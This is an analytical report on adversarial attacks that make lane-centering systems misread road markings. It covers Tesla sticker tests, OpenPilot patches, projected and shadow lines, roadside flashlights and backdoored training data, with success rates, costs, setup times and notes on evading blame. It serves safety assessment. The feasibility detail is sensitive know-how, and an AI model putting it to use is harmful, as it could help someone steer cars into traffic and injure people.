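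It is unclear how many of the 151 events had to do with the paint, because AAA noted the condition of the markings at each event but did not break the results down by it. AAA suggests that surrounding traffic hid the lines in some cases. The low speeds also give a driver more room to recover, and the results may not apply to a fast, empty highway.

In an earlier road test, AAA met a problem every eight miles over 4,000 miles, Fortune (2020) reported. Lane departures and erratic lane position made up 73% of the errors on public roads, according to Times Leader's *AAA finds active driving assistance systems do less to assist drivers* (2020). These figures imply one lane problem about every 11 miles, almost the same as in 2025. The comparison doesn't show progress, but it is only weak evidence that the systems haven't improved, because the cars, routes and traffic were different.

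The main evidence on bad weather is AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), which tested four popular vehicles on a closed course. In simulated moderate to heavy rain, cars with lane keeping assistance on strayed outside the lane markings in 69% of runs, according to AAA's *Rained Out*. Bugs and grime on the windshield made little difference.

The cars also failed in 37% of runs in ideal conditions, according to MotorBiscuit's *AAA Says Rain Hampers Driving Assistance Tech*, so rain accounts for about 32 percentage points of the 69% that is often quoted alone. The test also reproduced only part of rain's effect. *AAA research reveals that heavy rain often defeats ADAS functions* (Butcher, 2021) explains that the water came from a spraying system mounted on the car and did not reach the pavement, so the road had none of the reflections that did so much harm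 in LanEvil.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has added "robustness layers" to its 2026 crash avoidance tests to make the conditions less ideal. But *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, a study of how these layers affect a car's camera and radar, measured object detection, not lane line detection.

### From accidents to attacks

Ordinary failures show that a long, thin stripe roughly parallel to the lane can mislead a lane detector, as can a clear line beside a faded one. Tyre marks and shadows create these patterns without anyone having studied the software. The Mountain View case also shows that an error can recur at the same place, so a person could find a weak spot by driving past it a few times.

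The rate of one lane centering problem every 11.3 miles reflects conditions that arise by chance, and it varies with weather, traffic and road maintenance. It does not measure how often someone would deliberately create a pattern that misleads lane detection, which depends on how many people want to cause a crash and would choose this method.

An attack could do more harm than natural failures do, because an attacker can adjust a pattern until it moves the car as far as possible, whereas a tyre mark lies wherever a car happened to skid. Protecting a detector against one kind of error also does not reliably protect it against the other. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 tests, a standard method of hardening detectors against adversarial examples lowered the detectors' accuracy on natural illusions by 1.45 points.

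## How people can alter a road so that a car misreads its lane

Someone who wants to mislead a car can try thousands of patterns on a computer before altering the road. Since 2019, researchers have tested how well stickers, printed patches, projected light, shadows, objects near the road and altered training data can mislead cars.

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, sort attacks on vehicle vision by whether they target the training data, the trained model or the input from the sensors. Changing a road attacks the input. An attack on the model does not involve road markings and usually begins with breaking into the car's computer. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes such a break-in, after which the researchers steered a Tesla Model S with a wireless gamepad. Tesla replied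 that it had already fixed the main vulnerability.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they know its inner workings, while in a black-box attack they can only try inputs and watch the outputs, or rely on weaknesses that many models share.

| What the attacker changes | What the attacker has to know or reach | Most realistic test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marks on the road | The detector's input and output, read from a car of the same model | A Tesla crossing an intersection |
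| Printed patch on the road | A full copy of the software | Recorded drives, a miniature road and a driving simulator |
| Projected light | Nothing about the software | A Tesla at night |
| Shadow | Nothing about the victim's software | A Honda Civic running OpenPilot on a private test lane |
| Object beside the road | Black-box access for a flashlight, white-box for a patch | A research vehicle at five places |
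| Back of the vehicle ahead | A full copy of the software | A driving simulator |
| Training data | A way to get altered examples into the training set | Physical vehicles, and photographs of closed roads |

Many of these results describe older systems. The experiments with stickers, road patches and projected light date from 2019 to 2021, before OpenPilot and Tesla's Full Self-Driving switched to end-to-end models. The roadside results, the revised shadow study and the latest work on training data are from 2025 and 2026.

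### Each steering error changes the next image

Suppose a pattern on the road makes the detector report a lane that bends left, and the car starts to steer left. By the next image, the camera has moved slightly left and points slightly further left, so the real lines and the pattern both appear in a different part of the image and at a different angle. The pattern has to mislead the detector again from this new position, which depends on how strongly the pattern affected the detector before.

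By the time a car steering at the UN limits touches the line, it has turned by about 6°, which alone shifts the road 20 m ahead by about 2 m in the camera's view. A pattern that works perfectly from the middle of the lane may have no effect from this new position and angle. If the pattern fails for long enough, the detector finds the true lines again and the controller steers the car back.

Finding a good pattern takes thousands of small improvements, too many to test each one with a new drive, so Sato and colleagues calculated the drive instead. They started with a recording of an ordinary trip along the road. For each image, they worked out how the attacked system would steer, used the bicycle model to compute where the car would be by the next image, and warped the next recorded image to show the road from there. They then improved the pattern for the whole series of images at once, and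 repeated the calculation after each improvement because each new pattern would make the car drive differently.

The researchers searched for a way to bend the car's desired path as sharply as possible, since the controller would then follow that path. They could not search directly for a large steering angle because the search relies on gradients, which give the rate at which an output changes with each pixel, and the controller's calculations do not provide usable ones.

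Sato and colleagues measured how much the moving viewpoint matters by comparing patches designed for the whole drive with patches designed for a single image, seen from many random positions. At 12 m long, the single-image patches never moved the car out of its lane, while the whole-drive patches succeeded in 66% of scenarios. At 36 m, the rates were 50% and 100%. Longer patches work better because they appear in more of the camera's images, about 24 more for an extra 24 m at 72 km/h.

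The same difficulty explains why a high rate of misread images doesn't guarantee that a car goes off course. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks with misdetection rates above 70% could still fail to change how the vehicle drove once the test included tracking, planning and control. According to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), only some patches both mislead the network and cause unsafe driving.

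### Small marks on the road

Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to stop a Tesla from detecting a lane line. In edited camera images, strong changes around the line removed it from the system's output, but weaker ones hardly affected detection. On a real road, patches around the line removed it from the car's display, though the researchers thought a driver would almost certainly notice the patches. They concluded that the detector was robust and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

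Creating a false line was much easier. A few small marks added to an image were enough for the detector to report a lane with high confidence. The lab's suspicion about the training data would explain both results. If a detector has learned to complete a broken line from its remaining pieces, it may also complete a line from a few marks that were never part of one.

Researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stop. The Tesla misread the stickers as a continuation of its lane and followed them to the wrong side of the centre line. The researchers found that the car's steering decisions there depended only on the lane lines its camera detected, so nothing in the system checked whether the lane led into oncoming traffic. Tesla answered that this was "not a real-world concern" because drivers can override Autopilot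 at any time.

In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues automated the search for such marks. Several of them worked at the lab, and they used a Model S with the same software version, 2018.6.1, so the two publications are closer to one line of evidence than two independent confirmations.

The team treated Tesla's network as a black box, but they needed more access than an ordinary owner has. They reverse-engineered the software in their own car until they could replace the detector's input image and read its lane map. A search program then tried one mark after another, scoring each by the strength of the false line divided by the visibility of the mark. Faint marks that produced a strong false line therefore scored highest.

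The program found a mark that worked in all five scenes tested, including a dim underground garage and a dirty corner. Scores were highest on clean, uncluttered ground, at 579 and 563, and lowest on the dirty ground, at 108, because a faint mark stands out less against dirt. The high scores on clean ground are awkward for safety testing, because one would expect lane detection to make the fewest mistakes on a clean, well-kept surface.

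In the road test, the car crossed an intersection at about 40 km/h with nobody touching the controls. It moved 5.1 m sideways, more than two and a half times its own width, and continued in the oncoming lane. Jing and colleagues report that this shift took 0.918 seconds, which cannot be right because it would require a lateral acceleration of about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. At the limits in UN Regulation 79, the shift would take about two seconds. The deviation itself is on video and remains the most direct evidence that marks on a road can lead a production car out of its lane.

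### Printed patches

A sticker misleads a detector by looking somewhat like a line. A printed patch of the kind that Sato and colleagues designed looks to people like dirty road surface, and instead exploits the way a neural network adds up many small clues. As a simplified example, suppose that slightly brightening any one of 10,000 pixels shifts the reported lane line by 0.1 mm to the left or right. If the effects simply add up, an attacker who brightens or darkens each pixel as needed can shift the line by a metre. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the network's gradients to work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

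Sato and colleagues tested their patches on 40 recorded clips of ordinary driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They designed one patch per clip to send the car left and another to send it right, which gave 80 scenarios. A patch succeeded if the simulated car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds. The faintest version succeeded in 78 of the 80 scenarios (97.5%), and two versions that were more visible succeeded in all of them.

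The successful patches took 0.89 to 0.90 seconds on average to make the car leave its lane. A car steering at the UN limits would need about 0.84 seconds on average over the same mix of highway and local lanes. The patches were therefore almost as fast as those limits allow, and a better pattern could make the car leave its lane at most slightly sooner.

Sato and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the same system as the victim and can study it in full. This was easy with OpenPilot because its code is public. To see how much an exact match matters, they repeated the experiment with three OpenPilot lane detectors that differed considerably in design. Patches succeeded at least 90% of the time against the detector they were made for, and 63% of the time on average against the others. An attacker may therefore not need the exact version, but all three detectors came from the same company,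 so this is weak evidence about other makers' cars.

In these tests, a computer had added the patch to recorded images. To check whether a pattern still works after printing, Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch on paper at 1:12 scale and placed OpenPilot's camera in front of them. The patch changed the system's steering output from 0.9° to the right to 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° they had predicted. Under 12 levels of light, from sunset to an overcast midday, the steering angle with the patch stayed between 20° and 24° to the left. The camera did not move, so this test covers printing, lighting and the camera, but not what happens as the car turns.

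Sato and colleagues tested the patch in a driving simulator. It was meant to send the car into a concrete barrier on a highway and into an oncoming truck on a local road. They ran each scenario ten times from each of 18 starting positions, and OpenPilot crashed every time. Cars that started off-centre first moved back toward the middle of the lane, as lane centering should, and then followed the patch out of it. In the only trials with a real car, the researchers fed the false lines directly into its software, without a patch on the road.

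### Patches compared with drawn lines

In the road-patch study, Sato and colleagues also tested whether this design work was necessary. On the same recorded roads, they drew plain white lines in the area the patch would have covered. They tried every combination of start and end points on a grid and kept the best. With 12 m of road, the lines succeeded in 2.5% of scenarios, compared with 66% for the patch. With 36 m, the lines succeeded in 54% and the patch in 100%.

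The likely reason is that the real lane lines were still there. At the intersection where the Tesla was misled, the false line had no real lines to compete with, whereas on a marked road it has to outweigh two continuous ones. The two results come from different systems, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a short row of stickers would do little on a well-marked highway.

But the patch has this advantage only if the attacker has access to the model's inner workings. In 2021, Sato and Chen tested both methods on one detector from each of the four main families, and ran the patch attack with and without that access. The table shows the share of points on the car's own two lane lines that each detector placed correctly.

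| Detector family | No attack | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Black-box drawn line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor-based | 94% | 51% | 87% | 78% |
| Segmentation | 89% | 58% | 86% | 72% |
| Row-wise classification | 87% | 36% | 83% | 58% |
| Curve fitting | 72% | 53% | 65% | 68% |

On average, the white-box patch lowered the detectors' accuracy by 36 percentage points, the drawn line by about 17 and the black-box patch by only 5. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it well against patches but much less against drawn lines. Sato and Chen considered drawn lines the more serious weakness because they are far easier to put on a road, though less effective than a patch.

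In simulated driving, Sato and Chen found that the lane detector with the best scores under attack could be the one that let the car drift furthest.

### Projected light

White paint stands out to a camera because it sends back more light than the asphalt around it. Asphalt under a projector does the same. In 2020, Nassi and colleagues used this to show "phantoms", projected images that a driver assistance system takes for real things. They projected lane markings onto a road from a drone, and the markings guided a Tesla into the opposite lane, according to Power Systems Design. (Accounts differ on the car. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* names the Model X, while Sato and Chen describe a Model S.)

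The attacker needs no knowledge of the software, because the projector shows ordinary lane lines and the detector recognises them as it should. The researchers blamed the failures on the lack of any outside source against which a car could check its sensor readings, rather than on bugs or coding errors.

The same team made a driver assistance system accept false traffic signs that flashed up in a billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds. A false lane shown for that long would move the car only about 2 mm sideways, even at the UN steering limits. The projector must keep the false lines on the road while the car drives along them, because the system has to misread the lane in image after image, whereas it needs to misread a sign only once.

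Projected lane lines also need darkness, and Jing and colleagues argue that drivers would easily notice them. But the lines disappear when the projector is turned off, so an investigator who examined the road after a crash would find only the normal paint.

### Shadows

Sunlight can produce false lines in daytime. The brightness that a camera records at each point of the road is a product:

brightness = illumination × reflectance

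A camera records only the product of illumination, which is the light falling on a surface, and reflectance, which is the share of that light the surface sends back. Paint in weak light can therefore look the same as asphalt in strong light. Suppose asphalt reflects 10% of the light and white paint 50%, and a shaded spot gets a fifth of full sunlight. Paint in the shade then has a brightness of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, asphalt in the sun has 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and asphalt in the shade has 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. So a strip of sunlit asphalt inside a shadow is as bright as a painted line would be there, and five times as bright as the road around it.

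The 2026 version of *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack in which an object beside the road, such as a canopy, casts a shadow across the lane, and openings in the object let through strips of sunlight. The attacker never touches the road and needs no information about the victim's car. The researchers searched for strips that misled three detectors of different designs at the same time. They found that all three mistook strips for lane lines when the strips resembled real ones in shape and direction.

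The study attributes the errors to shadow removal, a step in which software brightens shaded areas to find the paint there. This step tends to treat bright patches inside a shadow as unshaded road and leave them unchanged. However, the study's main experiments don't compare detectors with and without shadow removal, and the strips look so much like paint that a detector might accept them even without this step.

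The team then ran OpenPilot 0.9.5 in the CARLA driving simulator. The strips made the car abandon a left turn, drift into the path of an oncoming car, or leave the road on the right. When there was only one false line, the software kept comparing it with the real lane line or the curb, and the car soon went back to following those. The car left its lane only when the light marked both edges of a false lane. Longer strips worked better, and faster cars generally needed longer ones, as expected if the error has to last. The longest strips succeeded in 93% of cases, which would be 14 of the 15 combinations of speed and situation.

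On a miniature road, OpenPilot mistook a strip for a lane line sooner in brighter light. The device travelled 63.5 cm before its first mistake at 40 lux, about the level of a poorly lit room, and 10 cm at 757 lux.

Finally, the researchers fitted a 2022 Honda Civic with an OpenPilot device and drove it through real strips of sunlight in a closed area. The system mistook first one strip and then the other for a lane edge, and steered the car into cardboard barriers. The test lane was 1.6 m wide, narrower than the car, so the car could not have stayed within it, but the test does show that sunlight on a real surface can redirect a real car.

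These results are more important because version 0.9.5 already steered with an end-to-end model by default, so the false lines to which the study attributes the crashes did not themselves steer the car. A better explanation is that the model responded to the strips much as the older detectors would have, and that dropping the lane-line step did not remove the weakness.

### Objects beside the road

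Some newer systems use online map construction, which combines images from cameras all around the car into a small map of lane dividers, road edges and crossings. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto have adopted this method, and presents the first published attack on it.

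The attack exploits a bias that the mapping models acquire in training. Most roads are roughly symmetrical, so when one edge is unclear, a model tends to draw it as a mirror image of the other. At a fork, it may then draw a straight road where one side turns away. Lou and colleagues checked 100 such places in a public driving dataset, without any interference. MapTR drew about a third of them as symmetrical, and VectorMapNet drew 60%. Walter Huang's Tesla also left the highway at a fork in 2018, although it used an older method.

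An attacker can strengthen this tendency by hiding the edge that turns away. Lou and colleagues did so with a flashlight shone at the car's cameras from the roadside, and with a printed patch beside the road. They found an effective position for the flashlight with a black-box search, but the patch required white-box access. One version of the attack hides a turn, and another makes the turn appear earlier than it does, so that the car plans a path into the roadside.

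In tests on the dataset, the attacks reduced the models' average precision, a standard measure of map accuracy, by at most 9.9%. That small loss had large effects on the route because average precision covers the whole map, while a car needs one particular edge at a given moment. In 44% of the targeted scenes, the planned route became unreachable because the map no longer showed the turn. The share of planned paths that ran into a real road edge rose to 27%, though the abstract gives 27% as the size of the increase.

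The attack also worked on a research vehicle at five real places with asymmetrical roads. At one of them, a flashlight at a random position distorted the car's map only mildly, while one at a position chosen by the search made the car map a fork as a straight road. Neither placement caused such an error in a symmetrical scene. Lou and colleagues also warn that if systems build a shared map from many cars' observations, one misled car could upload its false map and spread the error to cars that never passed the flashlight.

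### The back of the vehicle ahead

A patch on the vehicle ahead can stay in view for minutes, while a car passes a patch on the road in a second or two. In 2022, Cao, Guo and colleagues put an adversarial patch on the back of a vehicle in a simulator and caused OpenPilot, driving behind it, to leave its lane. The network calculates the path from a large part of the image, so anything in that part can influence the result, even the back of a vehicle. The attack was white-box, and the driver behind would have the patch in full view.

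*Beyond Crash* (2026) replaces the printed patch with one that changes during the drive. A camera on the attacker's vehicle tracks how the victim's car responds, and the system adjusts the pattern whenever the response differs from the prediction. Because each steering error changes the next image, an attacker using a printed patch has to predict the whole drive in advance. A changeable patch lets the attacker correct each error as it appears. The aim is also more ambitious, since the attacker tries to lead the car safely to a different destination without anyone noticing. The experiments used driving models for autonomous vehicles, so they don't show that the method works on lane centering.

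### Training data

The last method is a backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds altered examples to the detector's training data. These examples pair a certain object with wrongly labelled lane lines, so the detector learns to report false lines when that object comes into view. It works normally on roads without the object, so routine tests don't reveal the attack.

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) demonstrated a backdoor attack on lane detection for the first time, on large datasets and on physical vehicles. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) used mud spots as the trigger. The spots could have almost any shape, so an attacker did not need to reproduce an exact pattern on the road. The researchers also found that further training on other data may partly remove the backdoor.

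The newest of these studies, *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), used traffic cones. On 100 photographs from four closed roads, taken by day and night, the cones triggered the planned error 57% of the time. When the researchers edited rain, blur or obstructions into the photographs, the rate fell to between 45% and 49%. These figures are for single images, and the study's road test did not measure how often a moving car would misread enough images in a row to leave its lane.

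To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data, which is easiest to get when a developer uses datasets collected by others and harder when a carmaker records and labels its own. Anything painted or projected on a road affects only the cars that pass it, but a successful backdoor would be present in every car that runs the model, and an ordinary traffic cone on any road could set it off.

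## How far the experiments apply to cars on the road

Most of the successful attacks on lane centering targeted OpenPilot, which drivers install themselves by mounting a camera device behind the windshield. Most other people with lane centering use software from the carmaker or its supplier, and those companies keep their code private. The experiments prove that a lane centering system can fail under such attacks, but they are much weaker evidence of how many cars on the road would.

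### What the road-patch experiments leave open

Sato and colleagues chose OpenPilot because it was the only production lane centering system with public code. They acknowledge that they don't know whether their patches would work on Tesla's or General Motors' systems. They argue that neural networks are generally vulnerable to adversarial examples, so other systems built on them should be vulnerable "at least at design level". That inference is reasonable but limited. Some harmful pattern probably exists for each system, but an attacker would have to find it without the code, and the rest of the car's software would have to act on it.

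The makers could find out whether the results apply to their own cars. From August 2020, the researchers informed 13 companies developing lane centering of their findings, and ten replied that they had started to investigate. The Sato and colleagues project website reports no results from those investigations.

An attacker needs access to a closed system's model before designing a patch for it. Sato and colleagues assume that the attacker buys or rents the same car and reverse-engineers it, as Tencent's researchers did with a Tesla. But those researchers worked at a professional security lab, and a Tesla spokesperson said their work took "an extraordinary amount of time, effort and skill", according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*.

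The attacker could instead design a patch on a system whose code is public and hope that it also works on the target. In tests by Sato and colleagues on three OpenPilot versions, patches made for one version worked on another 63% of the time on average. Those versions range from 1.6 million adjustable weights in 49 layers to 4.2 million in 124, but they were probably trained on overlapping data, and networks trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes. When Sato and Chen compared four unrelated detectors, patches made without access to the model lowered accuracy by only 5 percentage points on average. A patch designed this way would therefore probably work on another maker's car no more than 63% of the time.

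All three versions date from 2019 or earlier, before comma.ai switched to end-to-end models. The software's age is less of an objection for ordinary cars. The average American car is almost 13 years old, so many cars with lane detection from 2019 will still be on the road in the early 2030s.

In the trial with a real car, the researchers installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and replaced the detector's output with false lane lines from a simulated attack. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs with the false lines and in none of the ten runs without them. The trial tested the controller, the steering limits and the car's real motion, but not whether a camera on a moving car would misread a real patch for long enough. OpenPilot would not engage on the Camry below 28 mph, and the researchers had no private track where they could lay a patch. *Safety Interventions against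 Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* also injects errors into OpenPilot's software, using error sizes from earlier attack studies, so it adds no independent evidence that the patches work.

Sato and colleagues checked whether the patches still worked when the car didn't follow the path they were designed for. In calculated drives, the patches succeeded at least 95% of the time when the car was a metre off that path on average, and at least 88% of the time from starting positions across the whole lane. Small deviations are therefore unlikely to prevent the attack. Traffic might prevent it, because the researchers assumed at least five seconds of clear road ahead in every scenario, and a vehicle directly in front would hide much of a 36-metre patch.

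### What the 2026 shadow study adds

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* avoids some of these limits. Its strips of sunlight misled OpenPilot in a moving car, even though the researchers had designed them using other detectors.

| | Road patches | Strips of sunlight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | OpenPilot | OpenPilot |
| Versions | 0.5.9, 0.6.6 and 0.7.0 | 0.9.5 |
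| Knowledge of the victim's model | Full copy | None |
| What misled the real car | False lines injected into the software | Real light on the ground |
| Site of the real-car test | Dead-end road | Closed area with a lane 1.6 m wide |

Designing the strips required no knowledge of OpenPilot, because they look like lane lines and every lane detector has to respond to things that do. They are therefore more likely than a patch to work on other makers' cars, but resemblance alone isn't enough. In one experiment, the researchers tried 2,000 combinations of strip size and position, and each detector mistook only 11% to 20% of them for lane lines.

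The study covers one system, whose design comma.ai has changed since version 0.9.5. The strips in the narrow test lane were about 18.5 m long, whereas the simulated attacks used strips of 25 to 35 m. The real test therefore doesn't show that the simulated lane departures would happen on an ordinary street.

Sunlight also limits when the attack can work. Using data for five US cities from 2021 to 2025, the researchers counted the times when direct sunlight was strong and an object beside the road would cast a shadow at least 25 m long. Both conditions held for 2% to 4% of daylight time, depending on the city, with the object mounted 5 m above the ground, and for 9% to 17% at 10 m. These figures are medians over many road directions, for an attacker who already has a suitable property next to the road.

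### Tests on commercial cars

Most of the direct evidence on carmakers' own lane centering comes from the sticker and projector experiments on Teslas. Both experiments used marks that look like lane lines rather than a disguised patch, and Tesla has since rewritten its software.

Researchers have tested traffic sign recognition on more cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks use stickers to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. The team designed each attack on two research models and tested 30 combinations of attack, research model, sign and car, three times each.

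The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested transfer between research models. One method that had transferred 89.8% of the time in its original paper failed on all four cars.

The other two combinations both targeted stop sign recognition on the same car and worked every time. One of them used a method that had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. Results on research models therefore greatly overstated the danger for three of the cars and understated it for stop sign recognition on the fourth.

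Wang and colleagues found a likely reason why so many attacks failed. Three of the four cars remembered a sign once they had detected it. After seeing a sign for one second, they still responded to it a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and forgot it only when they had driven past its position. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed every time the car could detect it, whereas a false sign has to succeed only once. In simplified form, if a car gets n independent chances and the attack fools it each time with probability p, then:

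P(real sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a car has ten chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time on each chance keeps it hidden throughout in only 35% of cases. An attack that makes a false sign appear just 10% of the time on each chance still succeeds at least once in 65% of cases. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with this memory included, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

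Tencent's researchers found a similar difference with lane lines on their Tesla, where hiding a real line was hard and creating a false one was easy. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on commercial cars, while most attacks on lane centering create or shift lines, so 6.67% is not a good estimate of how often a false lane would succeed.

Speed may also have affected the results. The test car drove at 5 mph, the limit in the parking structure, so from 50 m away it had about 22 seconds to detect the sign. At 45 mph it would have had 2.5 seconds, and hiding the sign from it would probably have been easier.

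The main lesson from this study for lane centering is its warning about research models. A commercial car may remember earlier detections or compare several sources before it acts, and tests of a detector alone do not capture either behavior. A commercial system may also be weaker than the research models, as one of these four was.

### Evidence on end-to-end models

As carmakers move to end-to-end models, much of the work on separate lane detectors will become less relevant. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end research models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that each steering decision changed what the model saw next. The researchers disturbed the camera images but not the other sensors, adding blur like that from sound waves that upset a camera's stabiliser, coloured strips like those from electromagnetic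 interference, or small digital changes that make software detect objects that aren't there.

The driving score was the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor, which started at 1 and shrank with each collision, red light run or stop sign missed. Continuous blur reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. It also pushed them away from the middle of the lane by an average of 1.5 m and 5.1 m, respectively.

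Most of the other disturbances barely affected lane position. In 33 of the 36 tested combinations of model, disturbance, strength and frequency, the car stayed within 0.4 m of the lane centre on average. Many of those runs still scored badly because of collisions and traffic violations.

The results were also erratic. Interfuser scored only 74 undisturbed, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored a perfect 100 in three of the tests with electromagnetic interference. All the runs used one 1,130 m route, so chance probably explains part of this. Sahu and colleagues show that end-to-end driving can be fragile when someone interferes with the camera, but none of their disturbances involved the road, so they didn't test how such models respond to false markings.

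*Beyond Crash* attacks an end-to-end model through something in front of the car, but its physical test used a small model car following another that had a phone screen on its back. The closest evidence on markings comes from the shadow study's test of a Honda Civic, whose version of OpenPilot steered end to end. But testing one system on one closed site can't establish that end-to-end cars in general are vulnerable.

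### Tesla's reply to the sticker experiment

In its 2019 reply, published with the Tencent Keen Security Lab report, Tesla dismissed the sticker experiment because the researchers had altered the road and because drivers can override Autopilot and should always be prepared to do so. Elon Musk was friendlier, writing "Solid work by Keen, as usual", according to the South China Morning Post.

According to FreightWaves, the Tencent team stood by its conclusions. It had shown that someone could influence a car's course without connecting to the car, and it asked makers to pay attention to the possible defects. In a passage of the report quoted by the security company Sophos, the researchers called the attack "simple to deploy" with easily obtained materials.

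Road crews, weather and traffic alter roads all the time, so it is a weak objection that the researchers altered the road. At Mountain View, a worn line may have been enough to mislead Autopilot. Relying on drivers to override Autopilot works only if they do what they should. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* cited as a counterexample a Tesla driver whom police had arrested for allegedly falling asleep while driving drunk. Walter Huang's case is stronger evidence, because he was awake and already knew about the problem.

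### How likely an attack is

Tesla also said in 2019 that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by any of the research in Tencent's report. Tesla has an interest in making that claim, and the statement predates most of the attacks that researchers have developed. The studies describe experiments and report no confirmed case of someone maliciously misleading a real driver's car, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

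The lack of known attacks is reassuring only if investigators would recognise one. At Mountain View, investigators could not establish exactly why Autopilot steered left, even with the car's data and measurements of the road. After an attack with light or shadow, they might well blame the driver for failing to react. A printed patch would be easier to discover because it stays on the road.

The main argument that attacks are unlikely is that simpler sabotage is already possible. Someone who wants to cause a crash can leave an object in the lane, which takes a few seconds and endangers every car. Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems, told FreightWaves that the stickers were "more akin to a booby trap" than to a software bug, and that it would be extremely hard to decide how far makers should guard against them.

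Attacking with a road patch is laborious. Sato and colleagues' standard patch is 5.4 m wide and up to 36 m long. They also designed a patch made of eight smaller pieces, each 1.8 m by 7.2 m, which succeeded in 93.8% of calculated drives. From product videos, they estimate that two people need 5 to 10 seconds to place each piece. Placing all eight would take about a minute in a traffic lane, not counting the time to move between pieces, and would require over 100 square metres of printed material.

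A misleading road can affect many cars while most drivers remain unaware of it. A very large number of vehicles can use the same supplier's camera system. When the security company McAfee studied Mobileye's system, it said the system was in over 40 million vehicles, though they would not all have run the same software.

The pattern could affect only a small share of the cars that pass it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of the cars on a road have lane centering, a tenth of those have it switched on, and a third of those run software that the pattern misleads. One car in 150 is then affected. If 15,000 cars pass each day, 100 steer out of their lane. The other 14,900 drivers notice nothing and have no reason to report the road, whereas drivers would report an object in the lane within minutes.

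The first serious crash would probably bring the police and a road crew long before the hundredth car. An attacker also can't easily choose which of the 100 drivers to harm, so the method is poorly suited to hurting a particular person. It better suits someone who wants to damage a carmaker's reputation or cause crashes that look like the maker's fault.

An attacker's ability to deny responsibility is also limited. The shadow study places its method in a "legal gray zone" because the attacker never touches the public road. But the canopy stands on the attacker's own land, and its two lane-shaped openings would be hard to explain in court. The study also notes that the attacker could still be identified even if drivers overlook the pattern.

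Presumably few people have both the motive and the patience for such manipulation, but no one can reliably estimate their number from the experiments. However, the effort required on a marked road has fallen, and the equipment for the sunlight test cost less than $250.

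## Whether the driver can correct the error in time

The driver of a Level 2 car can override the steering at any time, as Tesla pointed out after the sticker experiment, but may not do so soon enough. A car that steers as hard as UN Regulation 79 allows can touch a highway lane line within a second of misreading the road.

In that second, the driver has to notice that the car is drifting, realize that the system will not correct it, get a hand to the wheel and steer back. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel doesn't have to reach for it, but one who is looking at a phone may not notice the drift in that time.

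### How long each step takes

In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), Paula, Bauder and colleagues timed the steps in a driving simulator with 32 people aged 24 to 46. They modelled the simulated car on a Volkswagen and a Tesla they had driven on a winding country road. Such cars can run wide in a tight bend that demands more than the 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration the system may use. The warning to take over came only after the car had crossed the centre line.

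After 8.7 km of faultless driving, the simulated car ran wide in the same way while another vehicle approached. One participant had distrusted the system and was steering by hand. The other 31 all crossed into the oncoming lane when the approaching vehicle was 2.75 seconds away. On average, they spent 1.9 seconds there and travelled 40 m before returning to their own lane.

| Step | Average time |
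| --- | --- |
| From touching the centre line to the first hand movement | 0.37 s |
| From the first hand movement to the start of steering | 0.44 s |
| From the start of steering to the largest steering angle | 0.65 s |
| Total | 1.46 s |

Paula and colleagues give the total as 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. That range comes from adding up the statistical uncertainty of the three averages, and individual drivers varied more. The total also excludes most of the time drivers took to notice the error. Timing starts when the front tyre touches the line, because the drivers said this was roughly when they realised they had to act.

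At that moment, 29 of the 31 drivers had their hands on or between their knees. The system allowed this, since it showed its first hands-on reminder only after 15 seconds, as UN Regulation 79 permits. These times are for young drivers who were paying attention to the road and faced an obvious danger.

### Where the 2.5 seconds come from

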